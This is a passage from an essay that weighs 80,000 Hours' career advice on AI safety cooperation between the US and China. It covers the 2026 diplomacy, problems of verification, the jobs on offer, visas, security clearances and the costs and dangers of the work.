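Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version would let an AI system act alone in anything that counts as minor, such as shooting down a single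 drone. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Wider agreements face more resistance. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but independent checks go well beyond anything Trump and Xi have announced.

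### Would it be better to stay ahead?

Many people in Washington think the United States should secure its lead over China rather than seek agreements. Bessent told CNBC in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", and that China wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In November, he called a technological lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges Trump to reject any deal that weakens controls on advanced chips.

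How much this strategy can achieve depends on the size of the lead. By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and American companies had stronger unreleased models. The gap in computing power was much larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but Harding cites analysts who think the United States has only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power.

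A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and careful testing takes two months. It can run the tests and still be four months ahead, but it cannot do this repeatedly unless its lead grows again. If making a model safe takes a year, the United States has to choose between safety and its lead, and an agreement would help in that case. Trump's remark about guardrails suggests he would choose the lead.

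The two strategies don't exclude each other, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. They note that even Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead, accepts that such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The US government did both within a week in November, when the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to chips on the Monday and Trump met Xi on the Thursday.

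Cooperating while competing seems sensible for exchanges about accidents. An accident in a rival's laboratory can cause a disaster that crosses borders, so even a government that wants to win has a reason to help the other side avoid one. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, argues on similar grounds for practical cooperation alongside competition. It is much harder to combine competition with limits on development, because a country that fears losing its lead will not want to stop advancing, and one that is behind will not want to lose the chance to catch up.

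### Can either side check the other's promises?

Harding doubts that guardrails will meaningfully constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them. That doubt is reasonable, and it applies to the United States too, because a company in either country could train a model in secret or skip a test without a foreign government ever finding out.

MacCarthy and Schonander answer with a proposal for a less ambitious dialogue. Technical experts from each government would tell each other how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks, and each side would then do whatever it thought best. They call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. There would be no negotiation, and if neither side acts in return for the other's promise, neither can be cheated. They reject a more ambitious plan by Paul Triolo, an industry analyst,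 in which the governments would define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft.

Parallel action answers Harding's objection but leaves most of 80,000 Hours' problem unsolved, because it covers only the precautions a country would take anyway. When a country would take a precaution only if its rival did too, someone still has to be able to check that the rival has taken it.

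Still, talks could change which precautions a country thinks are worth taking alone. If American experts convinced Chinese officials that a certain kind of model was likely to escape human control, China would have its own reasons to be careful with it, whatever the United States did. Experts could also work on how to verify that countries comply with a treaty, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. That research would have to come before the treaty, so China specialists with technical training could usefully start on it now.

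### Do talks help Chinese propaganda or leak secrets?

Chinese state media have already used the talks for propaganda. Asia Times reported that they and other Chinese commentators presented the September summit as an American request, made because Washington feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. This irritates American officials but does little damage, and a government that refuses to talk also gives its rival material for propaganda.

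Leaks are a more serious danger. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange methods for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. A good test describes what a dangerous model could do, and a detailed one could guide someone who wanted to build one. The experts would have to discuss how to run and score tests without sharing the most sensitive questions.

Chinese institutions have also asked for more than safety information. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both access to American models and export controls off the agenda. That may be difficult because Bessent, who was to lead the September talks on AI, also handles trade with China and speaks publicly about chip restrictions. An official responsible for both safety and trade can easily offer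 a concession on one in exchange for a concession on the other.

Former American officials argue that talks also give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on who learns more, which is hard to judge from outside. A delegation will presumably learn more if it includes people who read Chinese technical papers.

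### Has a dialogue ever changed what anyone did?

There seems to be no study showing that a dialogue on AI changed the conduct of a government or a company. Such a study would be difficult to do because officials rarely say where they got an idea, and researchers can't observe what China would have done without the meetings.

The best-known joint statement on AI is discouraging on this point. In 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour talks, say each side already thought this was a good idea and the negotiators settled only when and how to announce it. If so, the statement may have reassured people, but it did not change either country's policy.

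Singer and colleagues' history of the Chinese association provides better evidence that dialogues help. Senior Chinese figures took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and some signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In Singer and colleagues' account, this helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, which in turn helped lead to the association's creation. The account is plausible and well researched. But it explains only how the association came to exist, and as of June 2025 the association's international work had not led to rigorous safety testing of advanced Chinese models.

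Dialogues may work best as preparation. It took an alarming model to get the two governments talking again in 2026, and by then the idea of human control was already familiar in both countries. That may be partly thanks to the scientists who had been meeting since 2023, although nobody seems to have traced any part of the 2026 agreements to them. The governments will also need people who can act on what they hear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise a response, the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process".

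## Which jobs does it recommend, and what are the costs and dangers?

In its AI review, 80,000 Hours recommends nine jobs: three involving technical research, three involving policy research, two advisory jobs inside AI companies, and translation.

| Job | How it could help | Background | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a Chinese AI company | Makes its models safer, and may later shape industry standards | Top graduate school, published papers, work at a major technology or safety organisation | Managers who do not care about the risks |
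| Safety researcher at a Chinese university | Solves technical problems and interests students and colleagues in them | The same | Junior staff need a laboratory that already works on safety |
| Researcher on cooperation | Finds ways for people and AI systems with different goals to cooperate | Multi-agent AI, game theory or a related field | It is a long way from theory to an agreement |
| Governance researcher in China | Advises the government from an institution close to it | Top Chinese university, a computing or engineering degree, ideally a policy master's too | Foreigners rarely get in |
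| China analyst at a US or UK think tank | Advises officials, informs the press and joins track-two dialogues | Mandarin, plus international relations, China studies or security studies | Few entry-level posts |
| Researcher at a group focused on the long term | Studies how to reduce racing, with less pressure to serve one country | Able to propose and run projects with little direction | There may be no full-time posts on China |
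| Policy adviser at a Chinese AI company | Designs internal safety rules and advises government | Policy or legal expertise and some technical knowledge | Safety measures can cost the company money |
| Policy adviser at a US or UK AI company | Explains Chinese views to colleagues and starts joint safety work | Policy experience and knowledge of China | Companies rarely advertise such jobs |
| Translator or publishing adviser | Helps each side read the other's work on AI | Technical translation or contacts in publishing | Few full-time posts |

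### Technical research

For most safety researchers in China, a university laboratory looks like a better choice than a company. Academics are less likely to speed up a commercial product, and they can usually publish their findings for other developers to use. They can still work with companies, as Peking University researchers have done with Alibaba on alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the Chinese companies on its list have tested whether people can trick their models into misbehaving. But companies have commercial reasons to run these tests, so the tests are poor evidence that their leaders care about catastrophic risks.

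Many of the people worth persuading now work in China. *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* (The Information) reports that China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. Few of the researchers in China came from abroad. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, China had only one who had moved the other way.

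A foreign safety researcher would therefore stand out in a Chinese laboratory, which has both advantages and drawbacks. The share of papers that Chinese and American researchers write together has been falling, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). This decline makes someone who can start joint projects more useful, but also suggests that starting them has become harder.

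Research on cooperation has the weakest connection to China. One line of work builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what a person wants from their behavior. Stuart Russell has argued that researchers need to extend this to cases where people and machines act in the same environment and respond to each other. 80,000 Hours thinks such research could inform proposals for coordination between countries. Perhaps it could, but a researcher in Montreal could do nearly all of it without knowing Chinese, and distrust between governments is a bigger obstacle to coordination than a lack of theory.

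### Policy research

Chinese think tanks have more direct access to government than many in Britain or America, because nearly all have official ties. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reports to a ministry, and most members of one security centre at Tsinghua University are retired officials.

The same ties keep foreigners out. 80,000 Hours says in its AI review that firm citizenship requirements are rare, but on its emerging-power page it says that people without Chinese citizenship find it difficult to enter Chinese think tanks. The more discouraging account is more credible. China's State Secrets Law creates legal risks for foreigners who handle sensitive government information, so the most influential work will nearly always go to citizens.

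Western think tanks are easier for foreigners to join, but 80,000 Hours warns that people who have worked at one with an anti-China reputation may struggle to work on coordination afterwards. In March 2021, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials, so an analyst there could have lost access to China without having written anything hostile.

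Members of the effective altruism movement interviewed 15 scholars of China, 12 from universities and three from think tanks, to find out what makes someone good at this work. Many of them warned against treating China as a single actor whose every decision comes from Xi Jinping. In "China wants a treaty", for example, "China" could mean the foreign ministry, a regulator or a few professors, and the difference matters a great deal. Some researchers explain Chinese policy by Confucianism without offering any data. Others decide whether China is good or bad before understanding it, or expect it to develop as Europe did.

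The scholars disagreed about a lot. Some thought that everyone who needs access to China self-censors, while others thought people exaggerate the problem. An editor had pressed one scholar to make a chapter more critical of China than the scholar thought was warranted. Nearly all considered knowing Chinese important for research, but they set very different standards for how well a researcher must know it.

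The interviewers found most of these scholars through their own networks, so the answers are experienced opinions rather than a survey of the field. They still suggest a simple test for would-be analysts. Someone can take one Chinese AI policy and work out who wrote it, who opposed it and who has to obey it, and if they find that tedious, they would probably not enjoy the job.

### Jobs inside companies

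DeepSeek has advertised compliance jobs under the title "AGI Legal Counsel". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tencent and Alibaba have research institutes that present their company's policy views to outsiders. 80,000 Hours suggests that both companies face more pressure to act responsibly because they are publicly listed. Shareholders also press for profits, so being listed is a weak reason to prefer them.

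It matters more whether an adviser can delay a product. A compliance lawyer sometimes can, because the company has to pass security assessments before it offers a model to the public. Someone who writes reports for the company's research institute probably can't.

At an American or British company, an adviser would more likely have to join in a different job and then create the role. 80,000 Hours notes that some Western companies avoid engaging with China because they fear a political or media reaction. But the US government now expects to exchange testing practices with China. The companies know the most about testing their own models, so they may start to want someone who can read what the Chinese side sends.

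### Do people still need translators?

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has pointed out that Western news about AI reaches Chinese readers quickly in translation, but the reverse is not true. An American official who reads only what the Chinese government publishes in English will miss the arguments among Chinese researchers, and might conclude that nobody in China is worried about AI.

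If Ding is right, translators are most useful translating from Chinese into English. 80,000 Hours also suggests that native Mandarin speakers could advise publishers on Chinese editions of books about AI safety. Books differ from news because a badly translated term can stay in print for years.

Language models can now translate a Chinese policy paper in seconds for almost nothing, which removes most of the case for becoming a full-time translator. Some of the imbalance remains, because an English reader still has to know which of thousands of documents to open and which translated words might mislead. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a plan for AI 安全 might be about loss of human control, hackers or censorship. A translation that picks one English word hides the ambiguity. One of the interviewed scholars skims documents in machine translation and then checks the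 important terms, which seems sensible. The useful work is now closer to editing and analysis, and people who want to do it should probably learn a policy field as well as the language.

### Who can get the jobs?

80,000 Hours thinks a mix of nationalities often helps in jobs that focus on coordination. Foreigners may be able to use the K visa for young scientists and engineers to take technical jobs in China. Applicants do not need an employer or host in China, according to the Shanghai government's *China rolls out new visa type for young science talent* (2025). The criteria are age, education and work experience.

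Details of the K-visa were slow to appear. Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* noted that the government had not specified an upper age limit, and eChinacities' *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?* reported that embassies had not yet published detailed procedures. Anyone who plans to rely on the visa should ask an embassy how it works now, and will still need to find a laboratory willing to hire them.

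Chinese citizens who want to train in the West face different problems. 80,000 Hours tells aspiring safety researchers to study at top graduate schools anywhere in the world, but *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that the United States decided in July 2026 to limit student visas to four years. American doctorates usually take longer. Since 2020, Britain has also required security vetting for Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI.

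American restrictions now reach beyond Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime, the companies that the AI review warns about. The main tool is the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling controlled technology to a listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

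The Pentagon has a separate list of "Chinese military companies". *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that Alibaba and Baidu both reject that label. On 24 November, the Commerce Department also put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List because it suspected that advanced AI chips were reaching China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). So at least six of the nine companies that 80,000 Hours names are on an American list or have come close to being put on one.

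Neither list bans anyone from working for these companies. But a company could be added to a list a year after someone joins it, and American partners may then be reluctant to work with that person. It is prudent to assume this could happen at any large Chinese AI company.

### Does time in China close government jobs?

An American who wants to advise the US government on China needs to know the country well, but the time and contacts this takes may make them harder to hire. Only US citizens can get an American security clearance, and significant ties to China can disqualify a citizen. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner's suggestion that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. It has also heard that even visiting China might rule someone out of some Western government jobs.

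Other evidence is more encouraging. China is on the list of preferred countries for the Boren Awards, which fund language study for future federal employees. Matthew Pottinger was a journalist in Beijing from 1998 to 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he lived there in a friendlier period, and an investigator would view work for Western news organisations very differently from work for a Chinese state institute. In early 2025, the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with ties to China.

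80,000 Hours is uncertain how much damage time in China does, and advises readers to ask people inside the organisations they hope to join. They should ask before moving, because they can't undo a year in Beijing afterwards. Studying Mandarin in Taiwan would probably raise fewer questions, though 80,000 Hours does not suggest it. Only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it names are likely to need a security clearance, so time in China is probably still an advantage for most of their analysts.

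### How long does the preparation take?

The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, has estimated that English speakers need about 2,200 class hours to reach a professional level in Mandarin, compared with 575 to 600 for French or Spanish. 80,000 Hours uses these figures to suggest that Chinese takes around 18 months of full-time study. Fitting 2,200 hours into 18 months would require about 28 hours of class every week without a holiday. Chinese university courses typically run three hours a day, five days a week, and at that pace 2,200 hours would take nearly three years.

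Conversational Chinese takes less time, perhaps six to 18 months. Benjamin Todd reports learning two to three times faster than usual by living in China, practising one to one and using flashcard software, but that is only one person's experience. At the prices 80,000 Hours gives, which are several years old, 18 months of university classes in Beijing would cost roughly $27,000 to $31,000 including living expenses, not counting lost salary.

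It also recommends spending at least a year in the country. One of the interviewed scholars spent the first six months of a year's fieldwork getting access to the right people and did no interviews in that time.

Two prestigious scholarships can help people make contacts. The Schwarzman Scholarship pays for a one-year master's degree at Tsinghua University, and about a fifth of all American students in China are on it. The Yenching Scholarship at Peking University offers more humanities courses and more engagement with Chinese writing. Both are extremely competitive and open to Chinese citizens as well as foreigners.

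A beginner who starts in 2027 might be ready for a junior job around 2030, which could be too late. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. But the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel that spring expected AI to beat top professionals at nearly all desk work by 2050, assuming it happens this century.

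If there is an even chance that the most important decisions come before 2030, that alone halves the expected value of starting from scratch. Some value remains because governments will still have to deal with each other afterwards. For someone who already speaks good Chinese, forecasts that these decisions will come soon are a reason to apply now. A beginner would probably do better to take a job in AI governance first and learn Chinese in the evenings. 80,000 Hours also thinks many people should start with another skill, but its reason is that doing so keeps more options open.

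### How could the work do harm?

The most obvious danger is speeding up AI. Safety research often improves a product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. A safety researcher at a Chinese company could therefore help it catch up with its rivals. Safety staff at American companies face a similar problem.

80,000 Hours also warns against acting alone, even when it seems justified. Suppose ten people each consider sending a bold proposal to a Chinese ministry, and the proposal would do damage. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it helpful, the chance that at least one sends it is about 65 per cent. If they voted first and needed a majority, the chance would be far below 1 per cent. But voting works only if they make their mistakes independently, and people in the same movement tend to read the same articles, so it would help to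 consult someone outside the movement.

Abuse is harder to prevent because the same tool can be used for different purposes. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square killings, and the engineer who builds the filter may have no say over which topics it blocks.

80,000 Hours points out that sharing information can also do harm, since openness about AI can help people misuse it and can make the race closer. An American who passes controlled technology to a company on an export-control list without a licence may also be breaking the law.

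Its main advice is to judge each company and team separately, talk to people who work there and ask whether the same harm would happen anyway. But if someone else in the job would do the same harm, they would probably do the same good too.

This advice is probably enough for think-tank analysts and translators, but it is not enough for people applying to companies. 80,000 Hours says that outsiders can find it hard to tell which teams have real support from the leadership. Employees may not be frank with an applicant, and the leaders may change. An applicant could ask whether the team has ever delayed a release, and whether its researchers can publish results that embarrass the company. Before starting the job, they could also write down what would make them resign, which is much harder to do after two years there, and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere.
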